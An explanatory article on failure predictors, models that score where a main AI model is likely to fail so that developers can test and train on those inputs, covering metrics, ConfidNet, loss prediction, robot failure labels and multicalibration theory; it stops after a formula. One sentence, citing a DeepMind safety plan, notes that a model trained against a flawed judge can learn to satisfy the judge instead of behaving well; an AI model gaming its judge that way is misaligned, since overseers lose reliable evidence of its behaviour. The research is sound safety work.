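# Predicting Where an AI Model Will Fail, and Training on Those Inputs

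## What a failure predictor does

A failure predictor is a model that estimates how likely another model, called the main model here, is to fail on a given input. The main model might be a chatbot, a coding agent or the software that steers a car. The predictor can be a separate model or a small network attached to the main one. Failure may mean a wrong answer, a low reward or an action that causes harm.

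Developers build failure predictors because failures are often rare and checking for them is expensive. A developer might have a million possible inputs but only the budget to examine a few thousand. If the main model fails on one input in a thousand, a random sample of that size contains only a handful of failures, too few to learn much from. A failure predictor helps the developer find more by flagging inputs whose scores pass a threshold or rank near the top. The developer then tests, labels or trains on the flagged inputs first. Targeted training means training the main model further on data in which flagged inputs make up a larger share than they naturally would.

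Flags can also be used to stop an answer or call in a human. This use has different requirements, and a predictor can be bad at it but still pick good training data.

### The loop

Targeted training repeats the same few steps:

1. Run the main model on a batch of inputs, preferably several times on each, since a language model samples its answers and may succeed on one try and fail on the next.
2. Have a judge mark each outcome as good or bad. The judge can be a person, a program such as a test suite, or another model.
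3. Fit the failure predictor to those marks.
4. Score a much larger pool of new inputs.
5. Select inputs, mostly from the top of the ranking, have the judge check what the main model does on them, and train the main model on the results.
6. Start again, because the main model has changed and the old marks describe its predecessor.

*What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2025) describes the kind of data step 3 uses. Each row contains an input, a description of the system that ran on it, and the system's loss. Including the system description allows one predictor, which the paper calls an assessor, to cover many main models.

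In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) carried out most of the loop but did not retrain the models. They took 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark, collected five answers to each from two small language models, and had an automated judge mark the unsafe answers. They then fitted a classifier to features of the prompt text and used it to rank prompts that were not in the fitting data. They were interested in the prompts with no failure in five tries.

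A model may still fail on a prompt after giving five clean answers to it. If the model fails on a prompt with probability p, then n independent answers are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 77% for p = 5% and n = 5. Broadwater and Broadwater therefore ran every prompt another 150 times, without giving the classifier those results. For Qwen 2.5 7B, 16.0% of the 4,923 prompts that had looked clean produced at least one failure in these runs. Among the tenth that the classifier had ranked most likely to fail, the share was 40.8%, or 2.54 times the average. For Gemma 3n E4B, the same ratio was 1.87.

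The classifier may have learned little beyond similarity to known failures. Ranking Qwen's prompts by their similarity to prompts that had already failed did nearly as well as the classifier, finding failures at 2.40 times the average rate. This is encouraging for finding more failures of a known kind, but it is little evidence about finding new kinds. The judge also agreed with a human rater on only 80% of 200 answers, and a predictor trained on the judge's labels learns to predict the judge's mistakes as well as the main model's.

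### Before the answer and after it

Step 4 relies on predicting failure from the input alone, which is harder than judging an output that already exists. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied both tasks in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They asked a model for P(True), the probability that a proposed answer is correct. They also trained models to estimate P(IK), short for "I know", which is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, without being shown a proposed answer.

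The right value for P(IK) is the share of sampled answers that are correct. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, this share is the expected reward, the main model's average reward over many tries on that input. If the model solves a problem on seven tries out of ten, the best possible P(IK) is 0.7 for every try. P(True) can do better because it also takes the answer as input, so it can be near 1 for the seven correct answers and near 0 for the three wrong ones.

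A failure predictor works without seeing the output, mainly to avoid running the main model. Judging outputs for a million inputs requires a million runs, and each run is expensive or dangerous when the system is an agent that works for hours or a car on a road. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues call their assessors "anticipatory" for this reason, in contrast to verifiers, which check a result afterwards. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that advance prediction is possible at least sometimes. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, can estimate the likelihood of success before generation begins, though less well when the model reasons at length.

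### Uncertain is not the same as likely to fail

A good failure predictor, fitted to a judge's marks, selects inputs where the main model's expected reward is low, even if the model is not uncertain about them. For example, a model asked to name any prime number below 100 may spread its answers over all 25 of them. It is very uncertain by any measure based on the spread of answers, yet every answer earns full reward. If the model has absorbed a popular misconception, it may give the same wrong answer to a question about it a hundred times out of a hundred, so the spread and the expected reward are both zero. A good predictor would select the misconception question and skip the prime number question, whereas a rule that selects for uncertainty would do the reverse.

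Models make confident errors often enough to matter. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports that a significant share of a model's wrong answers had high measured certainty, even on questions where the model had the right knowledge, while many correct answers had low certainty. The wording of an answer is also only a weak sign of whether it is wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on 142 factual questions, each in a clear version and one missing the key referent. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% contained no hedge such as "I think". Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, and unhedged ones 40.2%.

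The literature divides a failure predictor's own uncertainty into two kinds. Reducible uncertainty, usually called epistemic, can be removed with more data or training. Irreducible uncertainty, called aleatoric, comes from randomness in the outcome or the label. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the standard example of a fair coin, which no model can predict with better than 50% accuracy, however much data it has. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues note that a perfect failure predictor would have only irreducible uncertainty left.

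Training can sometimes fix the main model's failures on an input even when the predictor's uncertainty about that input can't be reduced. Suppose the main model solves a mathematics problem on half its tries, and is also asked to call a fair coin toss. The correct failure score is 0.5 for both, and no predictor could forecast the result of the next try any better. Training may well raise the success rate on the mathematics problem to 90%, but it won't improve the coin calls. A high failure score, even a correct one, therefore doesn't by itself show that training will help.

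The line between the two kinds also depends on which data one can collect. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a counterexample to a much-cited definition of epistemic uncertainty as "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data". The example has a hidden bit and two types of input. Type 0 labels are coin flips unrelated to the bit, and type 1 labels equal the bit. If all the training data are type 0, a billion more type 0 examples reveal nothing about the type 1 label, but a single type 1 example determines it. Similarly, in step 1 of the loop, if the main model never runs on some region of inputs, more data from the usual regions may teach the predictor nothing about that region.

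Error can also come from the choice of model. A straight line fitted to a curve, for example, leaves some error however much data is added. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, points out that one school considers this error irreducible because no straight line can remove it, while another considers it reducible because a better-suited kind of model could.

### A poor alarm can be a useful sampler

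Measuring a failure predictor starts with three ratios. The base rate is the share of inputs on which the main model fails. Recall is the share of those failures that the predictor flags. Precision is the share of flagged inputs on which the main model fails.

Suppose a model fails on 1,000 of 1,000,000 inputs, a base rate of 0.1%. The predictor flags 80% of the failures (its recall) and wrongly flags 5% of the successes.

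| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Successes | 49,950 | 949,050 | 999,000 |
| Total | 50,750 | 949,250 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 800 / 50,750, or 1.6%. That is far too low for an alarm, because there would be about 62 false flags for each true one, and anyone who had to respond to them would soon stop. But the flagged set contains about 16 times as many failures as a random sample of the same size, which would contain about 51. To find 800 failures by random sampling, the judge would have to check around 800,000 inputs.

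Enrichment, which is precision divided by the base rate, also equals recall divided by the share of inputs flagged, here 0.80 / 0.05075 ≈ 15.8. As failures become rarer, the share flagged approaches the false-flag rate, so enrichment approaches 0.80 / 0.05 = 16 while precision falls towards zero. With a base rate of 10%, the same predictor would have a higher precision, 64%, but would be less useful for sampling, with an enrichment of only 6.4.

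All this assumes that the judge checks each flagged input before the developer trains on it, so a false flag leads only to one unnecessary check. A developer who skipped the judge, treated every flag as a proven failure, and trained the main model to behave differently on those inputs would be correcting good behaviour 98.4% of the time. The 200 missed failures will go unnoticed unless someone also audits unflagged inputs.

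A threshold fixes one trade-off between recall and false flags. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises the ranking across all thresholds. It is the chance that a random failure gets a higher score than a random success, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. If the predictor in the example produced only two scores, flagged and unflagged, its AUROC would be 0.875, counting ties as half. It would still be 0.875 at a base rate of 10%, because AUROC does not depend on how common failures are. For comparison, hedging in the study by Sadi and colleagues separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.56.

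A predictor can also have a high AUROC without being useful. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that fall into repeating themselves until they hit the length limit. A rule that checks only whether a response reached the limit has an almost perfect AUROC, but it flags the failure too late to intervene. In one model, probes at every layer had an AUROC above 0.96, yet the best layer flagged seven times as much of the text just before the loop began as the worst layer did. The paper recommends fixing the threshold in advance, at an error rate suited to the application, and then scoring the predictor on its intended task.

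For coding agents, *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) proposes a more practical test of an alarm, which is whether the retry or other response it triggers repairs the failed run. The matching test for a sampler would be whether the main model improves more after training on flagged inputs than after training on the same number of random ones, which AUROC does not measure.

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the inputs that get a failure score of 2%, about 2% should fail. AUROC also doesn't measure this, since halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged. Calibration matters only for some uses of the scores. Taking the top 5% of inputs requires only the right order, and Broadwater and Broadwater used their scores only for this. Weighting each input by its failure probability requires accurate probabilities. On unfamiliar inputs,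 a predictor can rank well and still be poorly calibrated. When Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) on trivia, it still helped to separate the mathematics and code questions that the model could answer from those it couldn't, but its probabilities on those questions were poorly calibrated.

### Where the idea came from

In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described an extreme version of the problem, which he called learning with catastrophes. A catastrophe is an event so bad that it must not happen even once. During training the learner can ask an oracle whether behaviour is catastrophic, including behaviour in imagined situations, but in the real world there is no time to ask. In principle, one could solve the problem by searching every possible environment for one in which the agent behaves catastrophically, adding that case to the training data with a reward of −1, and repeating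 until none remains. That search is too large to carry out, so Christiano proposed replacing it with a second model, an adversary or "red team", that is rewarded for finding catastrophes. He did not expect this to work on its own. The setup also assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does. This is false if the oracle judges only outcomes and the environment can produce any outcome.

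Christiano's adversary constructs bad inputs, whereas a failure predictor scores inputs from any source. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research agenda from DeepMind, describes this kind of scoring. A reward model learns from a user's feedback to score an agent's behaviour. Leike and colleagues wanted the model to express uncertainty as well, so that it could help choose the situations where feedback would be most informative and tell the agent when to defer to a human or act cautiously. They also suggested training agents to find the reward model's weaknesses, which the user would review and add to the feedback data. They warned that this might need more data than was feasible to collect, and that existing uncertainty estimates were not reliable enough on unfamiliar inputs.

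By 2025, Google DeepMind's safety plans explicitly included the selection of training inputs. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) propose using AI judges in training both to assess behaviour on novel inputs and to help identify the inputs most worth training on, which are those that are informative and potentially dangerous. They caution that standard active learning methods, which use a model's uncertainty to choose data, often fail when the aim is to find adversarial failures. They also want judges used in training to generalise especially well, because a model trained against a flawed judge can learn to satisfy the judge instead of behaving well.

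## What the predictor is trained to predict

A failure predictor is trained on inputs that are each paired with a target, a number that records how the main model did on that input. The simplest target is whether the main model was wrong. Others are the probability it gave to the right answer, the size of its loss, and the time left before it fails. If an expert's actions are available, the target can be how far the main model's actions differ from them. For a language model trained on rewards, it can be the average reward over many tries. These targets differ largely in how much a predictor can learn from them when failures are scarce.

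### Right or wrong

Let y be 1 if the main model fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let p be the predictor's estimate of the probability of failure. The usual loss is binary cross-entropy:

L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

If the predictor gives p = 0.01 to an input and the model then fails on it, the loss is 4.6, compared with 0.7 for p = 0.5. Over many tries on the same input, the average loss is lowest when p equals the share of tries that fail, so the predictor can learn probabilities even though every mark is a 0 or a 1.

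When failures are rare, a predictor can get a low average loss by giving every input a score near zero. A common response is to give failures more weight. *ContactGuard* (Zheng, Johnson-Roberson and Zhi, 2026) does this for a monitor that predicts, before a robot's gripper closes, whether the grasp will fail. The paper weights each example by N/(2N_c), where N is the number of examples and N_c is the number with the same outcome. With 10 failures among 1,000 examples, each failure would count about 100 times as much as each success.

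With these weights, the scores are no longer probabilities. An input with an average chance of failing gets a score of 0.5, even if only 1% of inputs fail. The ranking of inputs can still stay the same. Weighting also adds no information, so a predictor trained on ten failures still has only ten to learn from. ContactGuard reached an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.97 in live runs with only about 250 labelled grasps per setting, but nearly half of the grasps in those runs failed.

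### The probability of the true class

An image classifier gives a probability to each of K classes and picks the class with the largest. The standard confidence score is that largest probability. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* that this score is high by design, for wrong answers as well as right ones. If a classifier gives three classes the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, its confidence is 0.6 whether the image belongs to the first class or the second.

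They proposed the probability of the true class instead, which is 0.6 if the first class is right and 0.3 if the second is. If the true class has more than 1/2, no other class can have as much, so the answer is right. If it has less than 1/K, the average over the K classes, some other class must have more, so the answer is wrong. Between 1/K and 1/2, the answer can be right or wrong. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the true-class probabilities for right and wrong answers hardly overlapped.

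However, computing the true-class probability requires the label. When the model's answer is right, the true-class probability equals the top-class probability, so the better separation comes entirely from knowing which answers are wrong. It is not evidence that a network could predict the true-class probability from the image.

Corbière and colleagues trained a small network, ConfidNet, to try. They first trained the classifier in the ordinary way and froze it. ConfidNet consists of five fully connected layers that take the classifier's late-layer features and output a number ĉ between 0 and 1. They fitted ĉ to the true-class probability c on the classifier's own training images, using squared error:

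L = (ĉ − c)²

They then copied the classifier's feature-extracting layers and fine-tuned the copy together with ConfidNet. The classifier kept using its original layers, so the answers ConfidNet had to score stayed the same.

Their main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), with errors as the positive class. AUPR is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. Unlike AUROC, it depends on the base rate of errors.

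| Data | AUPR, top-class probability | AUPR, ConfidNet | AUROC, top-class probability | AUROC, ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, one hidden layer | 37.7% | 57.4% | 97.1% | 97.8% |
| MNIST digits, convolutional network | 35.1% | 45.9% | 98.6% | 98.8% |
| SVHN house numbers | 48.2% | 50.7% | 93.2% | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.4% | 49.9% | 91.5% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.0% | 73.7% | 85.7% | 86.3% |
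| CamVid road scenes, by pixel | 48.5% | 50.5% | 84.4% | 85.0% |

On every dataset tested, ConfidNet beat the baseline that needs no extra training, but by a large margin only on MNIST. It also did somewhat better than the same network trained on right-or-wrong labels, which reached 48.0% AUPR on CIFAR-10 and 49.0% on CamVid. Corbière and colleagues suspect that the finer target helps when errors are rare. Binary labels treat a correct answer at 0.55 the same as one at 0.99, even though the first was nearly an error.

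*Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2020), an extended version of the work, used a ConfidNet-style score to choose data for self-training, in which a model's own predictions on unlabelled images serve as labels for further training. It kept only the predictions most likely to be right, whereas targeted training selects inputs where the model is likely to fail. No judge checks these labels, so the model trains on every error that the score misses.

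Later tests by other groups were less favourable. In *Learning to Predict Trustworthiness with Steep Slope Loss*, Luo, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested predictors on ImageNet, where the classifier got about 16% of images wrong. Predictors trained with cross-entropy, the true-class target, or focal loss (a cross-entropy that gives less weight to easy examples) accepted nearly every wrong answer as trustworthy. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the dominance of right answers in the training data and the complexity of the images, and propose a loss that pushes right and wrong answers further apart.

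Their result is a bigger problem for alarms than for samplers, because it depends on fixed thresholds. With the true-class target, an answer counted as untrustworthy only if its score fell below 1/K, which is 0.001 for ImageNet's thousand classes. With cross-entropy, the cut-off was 0.5. At that cut-off, a predictor that gave every wrong answer a 40% chance of being wrong and every right answer a 10% chance would accept them all, even though it ranked every wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than every right one.

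The benchmarks that compared rankings are harder to dismiss. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) tested ConfidNet and other scores on several image datasets, including some that differed from the training data. The plain top-class probability performed best overall. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) likewise found that no advanced score it tested consistently beat this baseline.

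The baseline depends on how the developer trained the classifier. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* that popular methods for improving calibration often make errors harder to detect. Label smoothing, which trains a classifier to be less than fully certain, lowered AUROC from 90.1% to 81.4% in one CIFAR-10 classifier.

### The size of the loss

Networks that draw boxes around objects or locate a person's joints have no true-class probability, but they do have a training loss. *Learning Loss for Active Learning* (Yoo and Kweon, 2019) therefore trains a small "loss prediction module" to estimate that loss. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, this is nearly the same target as ConfidNet's. The loss is −log c, where c is the true-class probability, so sorting inputs by highest loss or by lowest c gives the same order.

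The module takes features from several layers of the main model and outputs one number, and it trains at the same time as the main model. Yoo and Kweon first tried squared error between the predicted loss l̂ and the real loss l. This failed because real losses shrink as the main model improves, and the module mostly learned to follow the overall scale. They switched to comparing inputs in pairs:

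L = max(0, −s(l̂ᵢ − l̂ⱼ) + ξ)

Here s is +1 if input i has the larger real loss and −1 otherwise, and ξ is a margin, set to 1. Say the real losses are 2.3 and 0.4 and the module outputs 1.5 and 1.2. The order is right but the gap is only 0.3, so the module has a loss of 0.7, which falls to zero once the gap reaches 1. The module's loss depends only on the difference between its two outputs and on which real loss is larger, so the scale of the real losses has no effect. The outputs are therefore useful only for ranking inputs, and don't estimate a probability or the real loss.

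To test the module, Yoo and Kweon labelled 1,000 random inputs and trained both networks. They then repeatedly labelled the 1,000 unlabelled inputs with the highest predicted loss and trained again. On CIFAR-10 they chose each batch from a random 10,000 images instead of the whole pool, because the images with the highest predicted loss in a large pool tend to be similar. The table gives the main model's final score under three ways of choosing what to label. Entropy measures how spread out the main model's output probabilities are.

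| Task and metric | Pairs ranked correctly by the module | Random choice | Highest entropy | Highest predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, accuracy | 91% | 87.6% | 90.6% | 91.0% |
| Object detection, mean average precision | about 70% | 71.2% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| Human pose, joints located correctly | about 75% | 78.6% | 79.0% | 80.5% |

With the same number of labels for every method, choosing inputs by predicted loss beat choosing them at random by 1.8 to 3.4 points. In classification, the main model's output could provide nearly all of that gain without the loss-prediction module. The module was more useful in the other two tasks, even though it ranked only 70% to 75% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

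Later work kept the ranking idea. *Learning to Rank for Active Learning* (2020) argues that squared error would be the wrong choice even if losses kept a constant scale. For three inputs with real losses of 1, 2 and 3, predictions of 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9 have a small squared error but reverse the order, while predictions of 11, 12 and 13 have a much larger error but the right order. The paper replaces pairs with a loss over a whole list of inputs. *Task-Aware Variational Adversarial Active Learning* combines loss ranking with a method that checks how the chosen inputs relate to the rest of the pool. Yoo and Kweon had named the lack of such a check as a limitation. A module that reads only the main model's features is also limited to the information in those features, whichever loss it trains with.

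### The shortage of errors

ConfidNet learns from the mistakes a classifier makes on the images the classifier was trained on. Zhu and colleagues point out that when training accuracy is high, ConfidNet and the method of Luo and colleagues may have few or no errors to learn from.

One possible remedy is to train the predictor on labelled data held back from the main model. When Corbière and colleagues held back 10% of the data, AUPR fell from 57.3% to 33.4% for the simpler MNIST network and from 49.9% to 48.9% on CIFAR-10, but rose from 73.7% to 73.9% on CIFAR-100.

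The number of errors in each set explains most of this. The CIFAR-100 classifier was right on 95.6% of its 45,000 training images but only 66.0% of the 5,000 held-out ones. It therefore made roughly 2,000 errors on the training images and 1,700 on the held-out images, so the predictor lost little by moving to the smaller set. The MNIST classifiers were more than 97% accurate on both sets, so their 6,000 held-out images contained fewer than 180 errors, a small fraction of the number in the training set.

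Holding out more data would give the predictor more errors to learn from, but the main model would have less to train on and get worse. This approach suits a main model that does much better on its training data than on new data, and the lost training data matters most when labels are expensive. Zhu and colleagues also describe a method that needs no held-out data. It records how often the classifier gets each image right during training, and trains the classifier to be more confident on images it has gotten right more often.

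Developers can often collect a language model's or robot's errors on new inputs without giving up training data, but they have to do extra runs and judge the results.

### Marking the steps before a failure

A predictor can give a score at each step of a robot's attempt at a task. It can be trained to predict the time remaining before failure, t_fail − t, with squared error as the loss, but successful attempts have no failure time, so they can't be used in training. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, used the failure time to decide which steps to label as failures, then trained on those labels with weighted binary cross-entropy.

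Their main models take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. The predictor is a small recurrent network that reads the main model's internal activations step by step. They defined the failure time as the first moment when the decisive mistake becomes apparent, or when a human operator would take over. Google's Gemini model identified these times from video for about one cent per failed attempt.

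Podolinsky and colleagues compared four ways of labeling failed attempts. In all four, every step of a successful attempt is labeled 0. The last three columns of the table give results on tasks not used in training, in a simulated benchmark called LIBERO-X. The score is the share of failures caught before they happen, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%.

| Steps marked 1 | Steps marked 0 | Steps left out | New task | New combination of familiar elements | New skill |
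|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All up to the failure | None | After the failure | 40.2% | 47.0% | 39.0% |
| About 2.4 seconds before the failure | All earlier | After the failure | 39.9% | 36.6% | 25.5% |
| All | None | None | 38.4% | 31.3% | 21.6% |
| From 2.4 seconds before the failure to the end | All earlier | None | 31.3% | 25.0% | 17.0% |

Marking every step before the failure scored highest in all three columns, by a wide margin for new combinations and new skills. For merely new tasks, its lead over the next two schemes was too small to mean much. On a second benchmark, LIBERO-10, the advantage was slight or absent. With one of the two robot models tested there, two other schemes scored higher on unseen tasks, but results varied so much between test splits that the order may be due to chance.

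Podolinsky and colleagues explain the result by noting that steps after the failure show a dropped bowl or an empty gripper, so a predictor trained on them learns to recognise failures that have already happened. This can't fully explain the result, because the second scheme also leaves out those steps and still does much worse on new skills. It labels the early steps of a failed attempt as successes, so the predictor has to learn whether failure is seconds away, whereas under the best-performing scheme it learns whether the attempt will fail at all. The scoring rule also favours that scheme, since an alarm at any time before the failure counts as a success. Predicting whether an attempt will fail is more useful for choosing training data too, because a developer mostly wants to know which tasks will fail rather than exactly when.

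### One try is a noisy label

An image classifier normally gives the same answer to the same image every time, so one run is enough to mark it, but a language model's results can change between runs. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by running 18 models six times on each of 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants.

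The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often a model would get all four variants right on four tries each, 16 answers in total. The same five models averaged 86%. If failures were random and independent, a model with 97% accuracy would get all 16 answers right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The failures were instead concentrated on particular questions, which should make them easier to predict.

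Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, which a single try is enough to mark correctly as failures. The other half came from questions with mixed results, where the mark from a single try depends partly on luck.

This noise doesn't bias a predictor trained with cross-entropy, because the marks are right on average, but training takes more of them. The alternative is to run each input n times and use the share of failures as the target in place of y. For an input with failure probability p, this cuts the variance of the target from p(1 − p) to p(1 − p)/n, but takes n times as many runs.

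Those runs would be better used on new inputs if near-identical questions failed equally often, because single tries on many of them would average out the noise just as well and cover more inputs. Kelly and colleagues found that failure rates often differ between such questions. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the groups with any failure had failures on only one of the four variants. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, on 78 of 108 tries, while the other three variants together produced 11 failures. This favours repeating inputs, at least when a predictor has to separate close variants. It also suggests that other models' failures help predict where the main model will fail.

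Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed, so these questions are not a representative sample of what people ask. Failure rates in ordinary use could be quite different.

Repeated tries don't correct the judge's mistakes, because the judge may make the same mistake each time. In a check by a second model, about 3% of the answers marked wrong were possibly right. A binary mark can also group different kinds of failure together. About 5% of the failed tries contained no wrong answer, mostly because the model refused to answer or ran out of space. Training that improves a model's counting would not fix those failures.

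## When a second model can know more than the first

In most of the image-classification tests described so far, a separate failure predictor did only slightly better than the main model's own probabilities, and in some it did no better. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) offers a theoretical explanation by proving that a failure predictor can beat the main model's own estimate of its loss only if the main model's probabilities are wrong for some recognisable group of inputs. Anyone who can recognise the group can also correct the probabilities, so a failure predictor that beats the main model's own estimate is evidence that the main model could be improved.

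### The main model's own estimate

The theory covers main models that output a probability p that a yes-or-no label y is 1, for example that a borrower will default. With squared loss, the loss on each input is (y − p)². If p is the true probability, the loss is (1 − p)² with probability p and p² otherwise, which averages to p(1 − p). This average is the main model's self-estimate. At p = 0.9 it is 0.09, and it can be computed without labels or training. A similar self-estimate exists for every proper loss, meaning a loss whose average is lowest when the model outputs the true probability. Squared loss and cross-entropy are both proper.

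If the true probability is q instead of p, the average loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)(1 − 2p)

The last term is the self-estimate's error, and it vanishes when p is right.

Suppose a main model outputs 0.9 for every input, but the inputs come from two groups. In group A, which makes up a fifth of the inputs, the label is 1 half the time. In group B it is always 1.

| | Group A | Group B | All inputs |
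|---|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| Main model's probability | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| True rate | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Self-estimate of loss | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| True average loss | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Average loss if the model output the true rate | 0.25 | 0 | 0.05 |

The self-estimate is exactly right on average, but far too low for A and too high for B. A failure predictor that outputs 0.41 for A and 0.01 for B does better. Gollakota and colleagues define the failure predictor's advantage as the self-estimate's mean squared error in forecasting the actual loss, minus the failure predictor's. Here the errors are 0.0576 and 0.0320, so the advantage is 0.0256. The remaining error of 0.0320 comes from group A, where the actual loss is 0.01 or 0.81 depending on the label, which no predictor can determine in advance.

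### What the predictor can see

Whether a predictor can gain this advantage depends on the information it receives. Gollakota and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. A prediction-only predictor receives only p. In the example p is always 0.9, so the predictor must give every input the same score, and the best such score is 0.09, the self-estimate. An input-aware predictor also receives the main model's input features, and can gain the advantage if they separate A from B. A representation-aware predictor receives all of this and some further description of the input.

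That further description can be internal or external. Internal representations are the activations that small attached networks read from the main model. A large enough predictor could compute them from the input by rerunning the main model, so they mostly save computation. External representations come from another source, such as a different model or a human expert, and can contain facts that no amount of computation would extract from the main model's input. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses an X-ray model trained elsewhere. The hospital may have less computing power than the developer, but it has the patient's history and the doctor's observations.

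Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, measured this kind of extra information in an emergency room. They studied 2,893 patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding, for whom a standard risk score uses nine recorded facts. They sorted the patients into 669 groups whose members matched on all nine. Any algorithm using only those facts must give everyone in a group the same score. On average, the physicians' decisions to admit or discharge still helped to distinguish patients in the same group who later had an adverse event from those who didn't. Most groups had only a handful of patients, so the data can't show which patients benefit most from a physician's opinion. The risk score was about as good as the physicians overall, so a second predictor can add information without being better than the first.

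### Calibration in every group

Calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, is a weak requirement on its own. Gopalan and Hu (2025) point out in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* that a model that outputs the overall average for every input is perfectly calibrated. The model in the example is calibrated in this way because it outputs 0.9 for every input and 90% of the labels are 1.

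*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced a stronger requirement, multicalibration, out of concern for fairness. A lender could assign every member of a disadvantaged community the community's average repayment rate. Those forecasts would be calibrated for the community as a whole, but the lender would turn down members who were likely to repay. Multicalibration requires forecasts to be calibrated within each of a large collection of groups, which may overlap.

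The collection can't include every possible group, because each input would then be its own group and the forecasts would have to be perfect. Some groups also do better than forecast by luck, and one can always find them once the outcomes are known. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore include only groups that a specified kind of computation, such as a small decision tree, can pick out from the data in advance. Allowing a richer kind of computation makes the requirement stricter.

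Gollakota and colleagues express the requirement with weights. A function c assigns each input a weight between −1 and 1, based on whatever the failure predictor is allowed to see. The multicalibration error is the largest value of

|average of (y − p) × c|

over all the weight functions in the collection. If c is 1 on group A and 0 elsewhere, the example gives 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.9) = −0.08, an error of 0.08. With c equal to 1 everywhere, the two groups cancel and the error is zero.

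Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also show how to repair a model. The procedure searches inputs with about the same forecast for a group whose average outcome differs from that forecast. It shifts the group's forecasts to match the average outcome, then searches again, because the shift can create a mismatch in an overlapping group. Each shift lowers the average squared loss by roughly the group's share of the inputs times the square of the shift, so the procedure has to end. In the example, it ends after two shifts. Moving A from 0.9 to 0.5 lowers the loss by 0.2 × 0.4² = 0.032, and moving B from 0.9 to 1 lowers it by 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.008. Together they reduce the average loss from 0.09 to 0.05.

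### Why the two problems are the same

For a single input with squared loss, the difference between the actual loss and the self-estimate is

(y − p)² − p(1 − p) = (y − p)(1 − 2p)

The main model's output determines the factor 1 − 2p, so forecasting how far the loss will depart from the self-estimate is the same task as forecasting the main model's error, y − p. If a predictor can forecast that error even slightly, adding a small fraction of the forecast to p will improve p.

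The main theorem makes this precise. For a given class of failure predictors,

½ × largest advantage ≤ multicalibration error ≤ √(largest advantage)

The weights in the middle term are the difference between the predictor's score and the self-estimate, times 1 − 2p. The class on the right is slightly larger than the one on the left, because it also includes blends of each predictor with the self-estimate. In the two-group example, the multicalibration error with these weights is 0.0256, which lies between 0.0128 and 0.16. The bounds are loose, but together they show that an advantage reveals a group on which the main model is miscalibrated, and that such a group makes an advantage possible.

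The equivalence holds at each level of access. A prediction-only predictor with an advantage reveals an ordinary calibration error, an input-aware one reveals a multicalibration error, and one that reads activations reveals miscalibration on a group that the activations identify. So once training is over, a small network attached to a classifier, such as Yoo and Kweon's loss prediction module, either adds little to the classifier's own probabilities or shows that the classifier has not made full use of its own features. Gollakota and colleagues note that the attached network may still help during training, and that it is more clearly useful in tasks such as image segmentation, where the main model may have no self-estimate to compare with. This fits Yoo and Kweon's results, in which the module beat the entropy rule by more in object detection and pose estimation than in classification.

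The groups in the theorem can still be hard to find. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that multicalibration is as hard, in the worst case, as a learning problem that computer scientists believe has no efficient general solution. So a developer who trains a failure predictor and gets no advantage has shown only that this kind of predictor found nothing with this much data.

### A useful flag contains part of the correction

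The formula for the average loss can be solved for the true rate:

q = p + (predicted loss − p(1 − p)) / (1 − 2p)

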